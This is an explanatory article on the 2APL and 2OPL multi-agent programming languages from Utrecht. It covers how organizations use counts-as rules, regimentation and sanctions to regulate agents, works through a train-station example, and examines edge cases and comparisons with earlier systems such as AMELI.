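# Programming normative multi-agent organizations with 2APL and 2OPL

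## Background: 2APL agents and the idea of an organization outside them

2APL and 2OPL are programming languages for multi-agent systems, in which several programs, called agents, pursue their own goals in a shared environment. Researchers around Utrecht University in the Netherlands developed both. Programmers use 2APL (A Practical Agent Programming Language) to write individual agents and 2OPL (Organization Oriented Programming Language) to write an organization, which is a program outside the agents. The organization tracks the shared environment, compares what the agents do with rules of conduct called norms, and either blocks a violation or imposes a sanction such as a fine. A system that uses norms is called a normative multi-agent system. N-2APL, a later extension of 2APL, lets programmers write agents that weigh norms and sanctions against their own goals.

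2APL agents are hand-written programs. Their "beliefs", "goals" and the like are data structures, and a programmer can trace how one leads to another.

### How a 2APL agent works

2APL follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. *2APL* (Dastani, 2008) presents the language through a running example of an agent that clears trash and collects gold on a grid called the block world.

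The belief base is a small program in the logic language Prolog. At the start of the example, it contains the agent's position, (1,1), the fact that the agent has no gold, and the positions of two pieces of trash, (2,5) and (6,8). It also contains a rule that the block world is clean if there is no trash anywhere. The goal base is an ordered list of situations to bring about. If "five gold items and a clean block world" is a single goal, the agent reaches it only when both conditions hold at once, whereas it could reach two separate goals at different times. The interpreter deletes a goal as soon as the belief base entails it.

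Plans come from rules. A planning goal rule (PG-rule) combines a goal to look for, a belief condition and a plan. The rule for cleaning, with shortened variable names, is:

`clean(R) <- pos(A,B) and trash(C,D) | {[goTo(A,B,C,D); RemoveTrash()]}`

The rule applies when the agent has the goal of a clean space R and its beliefs include a position (A,B) and some trash at (C,D). With the beliefs above, the interpreter can match (A,B) to (1,1) and (C,D) to (2,5). It then adds a plan to go from the first position to the second and remove the trash. The square brackets make the plan atomic, so no step of another plan can come between its steps. `goTo` works like a procedure call, and a procedure call rule (PC-rule) replaces it with a concrete plan. PC-rules also respond to messages from other agents and to events in the environment, such as a notice that there is gold at some position.

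When an action in a plan fails, the plan stops with that action still at the front, and a plan repair rule (PR-rule) can replace the failed plan with another. In one of Dastani's examples, an agent cannot take two steps east, so the repaired plan is to take one step north, two steps east and one step south, and then continue with the rest of the old plan.

External actions, which change the environment, matter most for what follows. For example, `@blockworld(east(),L)` calls a method of the block world, a Java object, and returns the result in the list L. The environment computes the effect, which the agent may not know beforehand. The agent learns it from the returned value, a separate sensing action, or an event that the environment sends. The method can also report failure, which makes the plan a candidate for repair. Even in plain 2APL, then, code outside the agent determines the outcome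 of any external action the agent attempts.

A separate file describes the whole system, listing the agents, how many copies of each to create, and which environments each can access. Dastani's sample file creates one explorer without access to any environment and three carriers with access to the block world and a database of items. The file controls access only to whole environments, so a rule such as "no carrier may enter the depot without gold" would have to go into the carriers' own code or the environment's Java code.

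### Norms inside the agent and norms outside it

A team that writes every agent in a system can build good behavior into them. Testerink's Utrecht master's thesis, *Norms for Distributed Organizations* (2012), describes early design methods of this kind, such as Gaia and Prometheus, which derive each agent from the design of the whole system. Agents built to the design will probably not do anything unexpected, but a change in the design can force changes in a very large number of agents.

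Many systems have several authors. On an online marketplace, for example, different parties supply the agents that buy and sell, and the operator knows little about how those agents work. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) presents a language for such systems. It assumes that agents are autonomous, meaning that each pursues its own objectives, and heterogeneous, meaning that outsiders may not know an agent's internal states and operations. Under these assumptions, a regulator can rely only on the agents' external behaviour.

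In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues use smart roads to explain the different ways to program a norm. The cars are agents, and the road infrastructure is their environment. A programmer can build the speed limit into the car's own software, which makes the norm endogenous. The norm is exogenous if a separate component observes the cars and evaluates their behaviour, as when roadside cameras measure speeds and register the cars that go too fast. An exogenous norm can work by regimentation, which makes a violation impossible (the road operator closes a lane), or by enforcement, which allows the violation and imposes a sanction afterwards (the driver gets a fine). Regimentation is not always practical, since speed bumps, for example, would physically hold cars to a limit but are unrealistic on a highway.

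Agents can violate endogenous norms. A car's decision procedure may take the speed limit into account and still select a higher speed. For Dybalova and colleagues, the difficulty is that without an external entity to detect the violation, it is unclear who would respond to it or how. The two approaches can be combined, as in their own framework, where an organization applies the norms from outside and N-2APL agents deliberate about whether to comply.

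In Testerink's version of the road example, each segment of road has its own organization. Electronic signs at regular intervals carry sensors that can detect a car's identity, lane and speed. The main norm is that cars stay below the speed on the sign. An organization can fine the owner, change the maximum speed or, if necessary, modify the norms themselves. It doesn't need access to the software that drives the car, but the car must pass a sensor at the relevant moment.

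The word "exogenous" has two uses in these papers. For Testerink, an organization is exogenous if it is clearly separate from the *environment*. Dybalova and colleagues use the word for a separation between the norms and the *agents*. Boissier, Bordini and colleagues (2010) do the same in *Multi-Agent Programming*, slides for a European summer school, where exogenous control means control by an external program. The separation from the agents is the important one for 2OPL, because its organization often contains a model of the environment.

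### In what sense the organization sits on top of 2APL

Both languages have an operational semantics, which defines how a running program can move from one state, called a configuration, to the next. Each step is called a transition, and a transition rule gives the conditions under which it is possible. In 2APL, an agent's configuration is a tuple ⟨ι, σ, γ, Π, θ, ξ⟩, which holds its identifier, belief base, goal base, plans, current variable bindings and incoming events. Dastani's lecture slides, *Syntax and Operational Semantics of 2APL*, give the rule for an action that updates beliefs. If the update turns σ into σ′, the agent can move to a configuration with belief base σ′ and goal base γ′ = γ − {φ ∈ γ | σ′ ⊨ φ}, where ⊨ means "entails". The rule deletes every goal that the new beliefs entail, which formalizes the principle that an agent does not pursue what it already believes to be the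 case.

The 2008 norm language applies this method to organizations. In 2APL, the configuration of a system is ⟨A1, …, An, χ⟩, where A1, …, An are the agents and χ contains the states of their environments. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues instead use ⟨A, σb, σn⟩, where A is the set of agent configurations and σb contains the brute facts, such as an agent being on a train without a ticket. The new component, σn, contains institutional facts, such as a violation having occurred. The organization derives these from the brute facts using counts-as rules.

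The 2APL semantics specifies each of an agent's internal steps, from selecting a plan to repairing it. The norm language assumes only that an agent's step has the form Aᵢ → A′ᵢ with the label α(i), which means that agent i can perform external action α and that the organization can observe it. Because how the agent arrived at α does not matter, agents may be written in any programming language, and the 2010 summer-school slides mention 2APL only as an example. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues do not assume that agents can reason about norms.

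"On top of 2APL" thus refers to origin and method, not technical dependence. Mehdi Dastani designed 2APL and co-authored the 2008 norm language, and he already noted in his 2APL article that a separate multi-agent level left room for organizational constructs. Only N-2APL depends on 2APL technically, since it extends the language directly and was first implemented by modifying the existing 2APL interpreter.

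The agents are black boxes, but the organization's programmer must have a reference to each agent's executable program, and every external action must be observable. The organization's program also determines the effect of each action, whereas in 2APL the Java environment does this. The organization can therefore observe and control far more than a road operator with cameras at intervals.

### The sequence of work

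The main publications appeared over about five years.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The article on 2APL; the first norm language, with counts-as rules and sanction rules |
| 2009 | Roles that agents can take up inside an organization |
| 2009 | Obligations and prohibitions with deadlines |
| 2010 | Constructs for changing norms while the system runs |
| 2011 | Nick Tinnemeier's doctoral thesis at Utrecht, on the syntax and semantics of an organization-oriented language |
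| 2012 | N-2APL, by Alechina, Dastani and Logan |
| 2013 | The framework that joins 2OPL to N-2APL, from Nottingham and Utrecht |

Because 2OPL grew piecemeal, its name does not refer to a single fixed language. The summer-school slides of August 2010 present it in essentially its 2008 form and still list "adding deadlines to norms" under conclusions and future work. Dybalova and colleagues instead use the version in Tinnemeier's thesis, where a norm has a condition, a deadline and a sanction. A claim about what 2OPL can express therefore needs a date or version.

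### The software and its present state

The group released working software for both languages. SourceForge's *A Practical Agent Programming Language* (2009) shows that the 2APL project was registered in September 2009 under the GNU General Public License. In October 2010, Dastani announced a new open-source release on a mailing list (*2APL*, 2010), with a plug-in for the Eclipse editor and sample programs. By then 2OPL had its own project, registered on 21 June 2010. SourceForge's *2OPL* (2010) describes a Prolog-based interpreter that supports three different norm specifications. Softpedia's *2OPL Interpreter*, a page on a third-party download site, labels the program "Alpha". Testerink's thesis added a new 2OPL interpreter in 2012 and a prototype for organizations spread over several locations. For the 2013 framework, Dybalova and colleagues give a public web address for the underlying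 2APL platform but not for N-2APL or the combined system.

Utrecht University's *Contact Information* names the university's Intelligent Systems group as the maintainer of 2APL, and the source code is on Bitbucket. According to the university's *How to Get 2APL Source Code*, the original platform still needs Java 8, because stricter security in Java 9 and later blocks the way it loads environments. The maintainers do not announce a fix, but they invite outsiders to submit one.

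Development moved instead to Java libraries. Utrecht University's *Net2APL* describes how the group rebuilt 2APL's concepts as an object-oriented library, OO2APL, and then extended it to run across several machines as Net2APL. A third library, *Sim-2APL* (2021), supports large simulations, including one that estimated the effects of norms on COVID-19 cases. All three libraries continue the agent side of the work. There is much less later work on 2OPL, and someone who wants to use its ideas today would do better to start from the published definitions than from the 2010 interpreter.

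## Counts-as rules: how the organization decides that a violation has occurred

Sensors can detect that a passenger is on a platform without a ticket, but whether this is a violation depends on the railway's rules. An organization therefore needs rules that specify which facts about the environment count as violations. In their 2008 language, Dastani and colleagues borrow the form of these rules from philosophy.

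### From Searle's formula to a program rule

The philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate behaviour from rules that create it. Table manners regulate eating, which people would do anyway, but nobody could play chess without the rules of chess. Searle called the second kind constitutive and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a bit of paper that counts as a five-euro bill. The paper's existence is a brute fact, but its status as money is an institutional fact, which holds only because of the rule.

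Davide Grossi, one of the language's four authors, had already built a formal theory on this formula in his Utrecht doctoral thesis, *Designing invisible handcuffs* (2007). The thesis treats an institution as a terminology that is valid within a context and is built from counts-as statements. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, by Sileno, Boer and van Engers, explains the idea with a ban on vehicles in public parks. In the institution with the ban, conveyances for people or goods count as vehicles. Bikes are such conveyances everywhere, so they count as vehicles in this institution and the ban covers them. Another institution might classify bikes differently, which is why the context matters. In *The many faces of counts-as*, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008) then used modal logic to distinguish three readings of Searle's formula. The weakest is a classification that holds in some context, and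 the strongest is a constitutive rule in the full sense.

In the programming language, a counts-as rule keeps the classification but has no term for the context C. It has the form Φ ⇒ Ψ, where Φ is a set of conditions and Ψ is a set of institutional facts. The whole program is in effect the context, so a programmer who wants a rule to hold only at rush hour must add "it is rush hour" to Φ. The syntax also does not distinguish the three readings.

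The language also requires brute and institutional propositions to come from disjoint vocabularies. Counts-as rules can have conditions from either vocabulary, but their conclusions are always institutional.

### The train-station program

The running example is a station where passengers ought to buy a ticket before they enter the platform. To avoid queues, nobody checks them one by one at the entrance. The program of Dastani and colleagues has five parts. The table goes through every line of it, with a minus sign for "not":

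| Part | Line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | `passenger PassProg 1` | Create one agent, called `passenger`, from the program file `PassProg` |
| Facts | `{-at_platform, -in_train, -ticket}` | At the start, the passenger is neither on the platform nor in the train and has no ticket |
| Effects | `{-at_platform} enter {at_platform}` | Someone who is not on the platform can enter it |
| Effects | `{-ticket} buy_ticket {ticket}` | Someone without a ticket can get one |
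| Effects | `{at_platform, -in_train} embark {-at_platform, in_train}` | Boarding moves the passenger from the platform to the train |
| Counts-as rules | `{at_platform, -ticket} ⇒ {viol_1}` | Being on the platform without a ticket is a violation |
| Counts-as rules | `{in_train, -ticket} ⇒ {viol_⊥}` | Being in the train without a ticket must never happen |
| Sanction rules | `{viol_1} ⇒ {fined_10}` | The first violation leads to a fine of 10 euros |

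Each effect has a precondition, an action and a postcondition. The postcondition lists only what changes, so `enter` puts the passenger on the platform and leaves the ticket unchanged.

The organization refuses any action that would lead to a state where the reserved symbol `viol_⊥` holds. The sanction rule goes in the opposite direction from the counts-as rules, from an institutional fact to a brute one.

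In the program, `ticket` and `fined_10` are brute facts simply because they belong to the environment that the organization tracks. Searle uses "brute" differently. For him, tickets and fines would be institutional facts because they exist only through institutions, and money is one of his own examples.

The facts also don't identify a passenger. That works when there is only one, but if the first line created two, they would share a single `ticket`. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) solves this with variables. Its rule `at_platform(X), not ticket(X) => viol_ticket(X)` applies to each passenger X separately.

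### Computing the institutional facts

Let X be a set of facts and R a set of rules. A rule is applicable in X if X entails its condition:

Appl(X) = {Φ ⇒ Ψ in R | X ⊨ Φ}

The closure of X under R, written Cl(X), is the result of applying rules until nothing new appears. Write cons(S) for all the conclusions of a set of rules S. Then:

Cl₀(X) = X ∪ cons(Appl(X))

Clₙ₊₁(X) = Clₙ(X) ∪ cons(Appl(Clₙ(X)))

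A finite set of rules without variables can add only finitely many facts, so eventually a step adds nothing, and the set of facts at that point is the closure. Aştefănoaei and colleagues note that with variables the computation does not always terminate.

After an action has produced the new brute facts σ′b, the organization computes the new institutional facts σ′n with the counts-as rules:

σ′n = Cl(σ′b) \ σ′b

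The last step removes the brute facts from the closure, so no brute fact counts as itself. Boella and van der Torre argue that a logic of counts-as should have this property, because a physical fact is not a legal category.

If the passenger enters without buying a ticket, the brute facts are {at_platform, -in_train, -ticket}. The first counts-as rule applies because both of its conditions are in the set, but the second does not because `in_train` is missing. Cl₀ therefore adds `viol_1`. No rule has `viol_1` as a condition, so Cl₁ adds nothing. Removing the brute facts leaves σ′n = {viol_1}.

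If the passenger buys a ticket first, the brute facts after entering are {at_platform, -in_train, ticket}. Neither rule applies, so the closure equals the set of brute facts and σ′n is empty. The organization finds no violation, but it does not derive a fact such as "the passenger has complied" either.

Entailment requires negative facts to be stated explicitly. If the programmer forgot to list `-ticket` at the start, neither counts-as rule would apply when the passenger walked onto the platform and into the train, because each rule's second condition would be missing from the set. Aştefănoaei and colleagues avoid this problem in their prototype by treating any fact not in the set as false.

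### Rules that contradict one another

Dastani and colleagues place three constraints on a set of rules. The set must be finite. Each condition must have exactly one consequent, so a programmer who wants two conclusions from the same condition puts both in one consequent set. If the consequents of two rules contradict each other, their conditions must too. For example, a programmer could add {at_platform, ticket} ⇒ {-viol_1} to the station program. Its consequent contradicts that of the first rule, but no state satisfies both conditions, because the passenger cannot both have and lack a ticket.

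They warn that the closure can still become inconsistent if the rules are badly defined, as with the pair {p ⇒ q, q ⇒ -p}, where p and q are institutional facts. Starting from p, the first rule adds q and the second adds -p, so the normative state contains both p and -p. The pair still satisfies the third constraint, which only rules out contradictions between consequents, because q does not contradict -p.

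However, the example requires p to hold, and the organization starts each computation from brute facts alone. Another rule must therefore derive p, such as b ⇒ p for a brute fact b. The consequents of b ⇒ p and q ⇒ -p contradict each other but their conditions, b and q, do not, so the enlarged set breaks the third constraint. In general, before a first contradiction can appear, the conditions of the two rules that produce it must hold together in a set that is still consistent, which the constraint rules out. A complete set of counts-as rules that satisfies the constraint therefore cannot produce a contradiction if the brute facts are consistent, but a program that nobody has checked against the constraint might.

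In such a program, the organization would refuse the action, because an inconsistent set entails everything, including `viol_⊥`. The agent could not tell the mistake in the rules from a prohibition.

### Bridge rules and institutional rules

Both counts-as rules in the station program derive institutional facts from brute facts, and Dastani and colleagues call such rules bridge rules. An institutional rule derives further institutional facts from institutional ones. The syntax also allows conditions that mix brute and institutional facts, although the 2008 classification has no name for them. In a traffic law example from Aştefănoaei and colleagues, speeding is a violation, and that violation (institutional) together with not paying the fine on time (brute) counts as another violation.

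An intermediate layer of institutional facts makes rules easier to maintain. In an example from Boella and van der Torre, a fenced field counts as property, and nobody may trespass on property. In the notation of the 2008 language, this could be:

```
{fenced} ⇒ {property}
{property, trespass} ⇒ {viol_2}
```

The single rule {fenced, trespass} ⇒ {viol_2} would detect the same violations. But in the layered version, a programmer who wants inherited fields to count as property too only has to add {inherited} ⇒ {property}, without changing the rule about trespassing. Boella and van der Torre compare this to data abstraction in programming, where a data type's implementation can change without affecting the procedures that use it.

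Exceptions are harder to express. Suppose that a fenced field is property unless it is by a river. Boella and van der Torre add a rule for river fields and give it priority over the general one. The 2008 language has no priorities, and {fenced, river} ⇒ {-property} would break the third constraint, since a field can be both fenced and by a river. The programmer has to change the general rule to {fenced, -river} ⇒ {property} instead. A standard example in the literature raises the same problem. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid unless the person is scratching their head. Each such exception adds a condition to the original rule. Aştefănoaei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counts-as rules usually depend on context. They suggest a non-monotonic extension, in which further information can cancel a conclusion, but do not develop it.

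### No memory, and no norms about actions

The organization recomputes the institutional facts from scratch after every external action. Suppose the passenger enters without a ticket and then buys one. After `enter`, the institutional state is {viol_1}. After `buy_ticket`, no counts-as rule applies and the state is empty. The only trace of the violation is the brute fact `fined_10`, which the sanction rule added.

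Aştefănoaei and colleagues keep this behaviour in their basic version and remark that ignoring earlier institutional facts makes sense in most cases. A norm about repeat offenders is not one of them. A programmer might try to use the fine as a criminal record:

`{at_platform, -ticket, fined_10} ⇒ {viol_repeat}`

If the station had several passengers and the facts named them, this rule would apply when it shouldn't. A passenger who had just been fined and was still on the platform would meet all three conditions the next time anyone acted. The rule cannot distinguish staying on the platform from leaving and sneaking back in, because both produce the same brute facts.

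These norms concern states, and Dastani and colleagues call them "ought-to-be" norms. They leave "ought-to-do" norms, which concern actions, for future work. The program can express "buy a ticket before you enter", a norm about order, only indirectly. This works because the organization checks the state after each action, so it detects when a passenger is on the platform without a ticket.

If the organization checks less often, it can miss that moment. Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe a variant in which the counts-as rules run independently of the agents' actions. A shopper in an unmonitored supermarket can then take a product without paying and put it back before the next check, and the organization never derives a violation. In another variant, the rules run after every action and violations accumulate, so the violation stays on record even if the shopper returns the product. Counts-as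 rules can therefore work with memory, but the semantics around them has to provide it. Obligations with deadlines, which the Utrecht group added in 2009, require memory.

### How much of counts-as is left

Sileno and colleagues object that the literature treats counts-as mostly as classification. This suits a definition such as "bikes count as vehicles" much better than a rule such as "raising a hand counts as making a bid", where an agent's action creates a new institutional fact. The agent needs the legal capacity to do this, which a classification does not express. They also cite the philosopher Hindriks, who argues that a classification has no role in an institution unless something follows from it. For example, Federal Reserve bills count as money, and money gives people the power to buy things. In the 2008 language, an institutional fact can lead to further institutional facts, a blocked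 action or a sanction, but it cannot give an agent a power.

This causes a problem in the auction example. Under the rule {auction_open, hand_raised} ⇒ {bid}, the bid exists only while the hand is up. Once the bidder lowers it, the organization recomputes the institutional facts and the bid disappears, whereas a real bid would still stand. The programmer could make the bid a brute effect of raising one's hand, just as `buy_ticket` produces `ticket`, but then the list of effects would establish the bid and the counts-as rule would be redundant.

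Dastani and colleagues answer this in their description of the language. Citing Grossi's thesis, they note that counts-as rules can show "a rather classical logical behavior", and they introduce institutional facts explicitly to trigger reactions such as sanctions. When discussing sanctions, they add that they want to specify computational systems, not imitate human institutions. This is a good answer for violations, because a label that holds whenever the offending state holds is enough to trigger a fine. But it is a poor one for bids, marriages and contracts, which have to outlast the acts that create them.

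Later work restored much of the missing structure. *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (De Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) writes a constitutive rule as ⟨x, y, t, m⟩, meaning that x counts as y once event t has happened and while condition m holds. x can be an agent, an event or a state, so Bob can count as a bidder, an utterance as a bid, and the presence of more than 20 people in a room as a quorum. The condition m plays the role of Searle's context, and Bob can remain a bidder long after the event that made him one. The model also stores such statuses separately from the record of which norms are active or violated, whereas the 2008 language treats `viol_1` as an institutional fact like any other.

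## Regimentation and sanctions: preventing a violation or punishing it

When a counts-as rule classifies a state as a violation, the organization either blocks the action that would produce that state (regimentation) or executes the action and applies a sanction (enforcement). The 2008 language handles both in one transition rule, and the programmer selects between them by choosing which institutional fact the counts-as rule derives.

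### The transition rule

Suppose the system is in configuration ⟨A, σb, σn⟩ and agent i attempts the external action α, which has precondition Φ and postcondition Φ′. Write Clᶜ for the closure under the counts-as rules and Clˢ for the closure under the sanction rules. In the rule that Dastani and colleagues give, the system can take the step if seven conditions hold:

1. Aᵢ → A′ᵢ with the label α(i). The agent can perform α, and doing so changes its own configuration.
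2. σb ⊨ Φ. The precondition of the action holds.
3. σ′b = up(α(i), σb). These are the brute facts that the action would produce.
4. σ′n = Clᶜ(σ′b) \ σ′b. These are the institutional facts that follow from them.
5. σ′n ⊭ viol⊥. The reserved symbol does not follow from the institutional facts.
6. S = Clˢ(σ′n) \ σ′n. These are the sanctions.
7. σ′b ∪ S ⊭ ⊥. The sanctions do not contradict the brute facts.

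The new configuration is ⟨A′, σ′b ∪ S, σ′n⟩, where A′ contains A′ᵢ in place of Aᵢ. The function in line 3 adds the postcondition and deletes whatever contradicts it:

up(α(i), σb) = (σb ∪ Φ′) \ ({p | -p ∈ Φ′} ∪ {-p | p ∈ Φ′})

For `enter`, it adds `at_platform` and deletes `-at_platform`.

Line 5 alone implements regimentation. The organization computes the result of an action before carrying it out and blocks the action if the result includes `viol_⊥`. Line 6 implements enforcement. Sanction rules have institutional conditions and brute conclusions, so one sanction cannot trigger another, and a single pass finds them all. Because the violation and the sanction belong to the same transition, no agent can act between them. Dastani and colleagues compare this to automatic traffic control, where a ticket follows an offence without a police officer deciding to issue it.

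If any condition fails, there is no transition. The brute facts don't change, and neither does the agent, because its own step is part of the same rule. The agent isn't told that the organization refused the action, or why. In plain 2APL, an external action can report failure and so trigger a plan repair, but the 2008 rule includes no such report. A passenger whose program allows only `embark` next therefore waits, perhaps forever.

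### The train station from start to finish

Suppose that the passenger enters without a ticket, tries to board, buys a ticket and tries again.

| Action | Brute facts afterwards | Institutional facts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | `-at_platform, -in_train, -ticket` | none | |
| `enter` | `at_platform, -in_train, -ticket, fined_10` | `viol_1` | Executes the action and adds the fine |
| `embark` | unchanged | unchanged | Refuses the action |
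| `buy_ticket` | `at_platform, -in_train, ticket, fined_10` | none | Executes the action |
| `embark` | `-at_platform, in_train, ticket, fined_10` | none | Executes the action |

The precondition of the first `embark` holds, since the passenger is on the platform and not in the train. The organization therefore computes the action's result, in which the passenger would be in the train without a ticket. The second counts-as rule derives `viol_⊥` from that result, so line 5 fails and the passenger stays on the platform.

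Buying a ticket ends the violation, but the fine is permanent. A brute fact lasts until some action changes it, and no action in the program changes `fined_10`.

The introduction to the 2008 article describes a slightly different station, where riding without a ticket leads to a higher fine. The program blocks it instead. To get the version in the introduction, a programmer would replace the second counts-as rule and add a sanction rule (the amount here is arbitrary):

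```
{in_train, -ticket} ⇒ {viol_2}
{viol_2} ⇒ {fined_25}
```

The first `embark` would then succeed, and the passenger would ride with two fines. Blocking needs no more checking than fining, because the organization applies the counts-as rules after every action either way. The article's reason for not checking passengers at the entrance is to avoid queues, which matter in a physical station but not in this program.

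### Hard cases

The cases in this subsection are deductions from the 2008 article's transition rule, applied to slightly changed versions of the station program. The article itself does not include them. In cases with several passengers, the facts are assumed to name them, as in the later version by Aştefănoaei and colleagues.

If we add an action that lets the passenger leave, `{at_platform} exit {-at_platform}`, a passenger can enter without a ticket, leave and enter again. The second entry is a new violation, and line 6 again produces `fined_10`. But the brute facts form a set that already contains `fined_10`, so adding it again changes nothing. After the first fine, the passenger can keep entering without a ticket and without paying more.

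A violation that lasts can be sanctioned more than once. Suppose a passenger without a ticket stands on the platform while 30 others buy theirs. After each purchase, the organization derives the passenger's violation again and reapplies the sanction rule. This is harmless as long as the sanction is only a fact in a set, but Dastani and colleagues suggest that the system could charge the offender's credit card. If it did so whenever line 6 produced the fine, the passenger would pay 31 times, or 310 euros, for one violation. The programmer could charge the card only when `fined_10` is new, but then repeat offences would be free again.

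The problem can also arise in later versions of 2OPL. Dybalova and colleagues give the example of GeoSense, a mixed-reality game in which a truck loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area. Their interpreter checks on every pass of its main loop whether the prohibited state holds and, if so, applies the sanction. A truck that stays in the area will therefore lose 500 points on every pass, unless the interpreter also removes the prohibition after the first violation.

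Adding the action `{fined_10} pay {-fined_10}` would let passengers pay the fine. If a passenger on the platform without a ticket tries to pay, the resulting state contains `-fined_10`. That state still violates the norm, so the sanction rule produces `fined_10`. The two facts contradict each other, so line 7 fails and the payment is blocked. The passenger has to buy a ticket before paying the fine.

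After that the payment succeeds, but it leaves `-fined_10` among the brute facts. If the passenger later tries to enter without a ticket, the new fine contradicts this fact, so the organization refuses the entry instead of punishing it. The same happens from the start if the programmer lists `-fined_10` among the initial facts, which is an easy mistake because the language requires the programmer to state negative facts explicitly.

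The last problem arises because an action's effects overwrite old facts, while sanctions are only added to them. A programmer might want to remove offenders from the platform with the rule `{viol_1} ⇒ {-at_platform}`. The rule never removes anyone, because its conclusion contradicts `at_platform` and the organization therefore refuses entry to the platform. A rule that confiscates a ticket from someone who has one fails in the same way. For Dastani and colleagues, a sanction is meant to return the system to an acceptable state, but in their language it can only add a burden, not undo anything. A simple repair is to use the overwriting function for sanctions too.

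**A forbidden state that no action causes.** Dastani and colleagues mention that the environment can change by itself, as a clock does, but they give transition rules only for agents' external actions. Suppose that nobody may be on the platform at night:

`{at_platform, night} ⇒ {viol_⊥}`

If the clock makes `night` true while a passenger is waiting, there is no action to block, and the forbidden state comes about. The organization then blocks every action except one that gets the passenger off the platform. For example, if somebody outside the station tries to buy a ticket, the result still includes a passenger on the platform at night, so line 5 fails. Every transition begins with a step by an agent, so the organization cannot remove the passenger itself, and the whole system halts if the passenger does nothing.

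A sanction can cause the same deadlock, because the organization checks for `viol_⊥` before it adds the sanctions. Suppose a program has the rule `{at_platform, fined_10} ⇒ {viol_⊥}`, which keeps people with fines off the platform. A passenger who enters without a ticket passes the check and then receives the fine. The organization then blocks them from buying a ticket, because they would still be on the platform with a fine, and from boarding, because they have no ticket. In the original program, which has no `exit`, they can never do anything again.

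Dastani and colleagues state that a system that does not start in a `viol_⊥` state can never enter one. This is true of the recorded institutional facts, but it does not guarantee that the brute facts never meet the condition of a `viol_⊥` rule. Regimentation guarantees that only if agents' actions are the only source of change and no sanction can complete a forbidden combination of brute facts.

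### Why let agents break rules?

Dastani and colleagues prefer enforcement to regimentation, mainly because regimentation "drastically decreases agent autonomy", while allowing violations makes the agents' behaviour more flexible. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, collects three arguments for norms that agents can violate. The first is that legal systems work this way, and software may have to take on the role of complex legal systems. The second is that an agent may sometimes serve the whole system's goals better by violating a norm, and the third is that autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot choose to disobey.

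The legal analogy is a weak argument when applied to the 2008 language, because its designers say they do not want to imitate human institutions. The argument from autonomy is overstated, since a passenger who cannot get past a gate can still decide whether, where and when to travel.

The argument about the goals of the whole system is much better. Suppose that someone collapses on the platform and the only person nearby has no ticket. A gate would keep that person out, whereas under enforcement they could go in to help and be fined 10 euros. The programmer could add exceptions to the gate, but only for emergencies they thought of in advance. A fine leaves the decision to the agent, who may know something that the programmer did not. This assumes that the agent can weigh the fine against its goals. If it can't, `fined_10` is recorded but doesn't affect what the agent chooses to do.

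Another argument for enforcement is that some norms, such as a highway speed limit, cannot be regimented. This argument supports using enforcement where violations cannot be blocked, but not preferring it where both approaches are possible. In *Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS*, Hübner, Kitio and colleagues (2009) give two examples from a university laboratory. The rule that computer access requires a username is a regimentation, because the login program can refuse a student without one. The rule that students should write a master's thesis in two years is a norm that they can violate, since no program can make them write.

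The 2008 language can also block an action only if the organization executes it. It can block a passenger from boarding the train because `embark` has no effect until the organization computes one. If the passenger were a robot in a real station, the organization would need a physical gate to stop it, because blocking `embark` would change only the organization's records.

### When to block

A sanction comes after the violation, so it suits harm that someone can repair or compensate. A railway can recover a lost fare with a fine. In a secret ballot, nobody can find and remove an invalid vote once it has been counted, so the system has to reject it beforehand. d'Inverno and colleagues recommend strong enforcement of conventions, along with a trustworthy third party, for systems in which wrongdoing can do serious harm, such as auctions, voting and electronic markets.

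In the 2008 language, the case for blocking irreversible harm is even stronger, because its sanctions cannot undo even reversible harm. But a `viol_⊥` rule has to be right in every situation, because a badly written prohibition can stop the whole system, while an unnecessary fine costs somebody 10 euros. The station program fines the lesser violation and blocks the more serious one. This division makes sense if the programmer can describe the serious violation exactly and agents can cause it only through actions that the organization executes.

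### Two earlier systems

Dastani and colleagues present their language as an answer to the shortcomings of two earlier systems, and their description of each is partly right. The first system combines ISLANDER, a graphical editor for specifying "electronic institutions", with AMELI, the software that runs them. They write that norms there "can never be violated by agents", because the system relies on regimentation alone. They say that the second, S-MOISE+, allows violations but has no specific response to them.

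*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a system in which agents never communicate directly. Each agent has a governor, a program that relays its messages, and each group activity, or scene, has a manager that checks messages against a protocol. In the paper's auction example, a buyer called BIGWire bids 18 euros for zero units. The bid violates a constraint in the specification, so the scene manager rejects it and the governor notifies the buyer. Unlike the 2008 rule, AMELI reports that the action failed and gives the reason.

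The description by Dastani and colleagues is accurate for messages and for movements between scenes. But in ISLANDER, a "norm" is a rule by which an action creates a later obligation. When a buyer accepts an offer, for example, the governor records an obligation to pay and deletes the record once the buyer has paid. Esteva and colleagues describe no response to a buyer who never pays. The only condition they state for leaving the institution is that the agent is no longer in a scene or moving between scenes. AMELI therefore does not guarantee compliance with the rules that ISLANDER calls norms.

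Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) made the same general criticism as the designers of the 2008 language. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, they found that implementations mostly constrained agents' behaviour and so severely limited their autonomy. One co-author, Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, was also a designer of AMELI.

A designer can sometimes close the gap by taking the decision to pay away from the buyer. In the fish auction that d'Inverno and colleagues describe, the auctioneer's announcement of a sale triggers the transfer from the buyer's bank account, so the buyer cannot default, at least if there is money in the account. The article's more general model of electronic institutions neither requires nor rules out any particular method of enforcement, so the 2008 description does not fit this group's later work.

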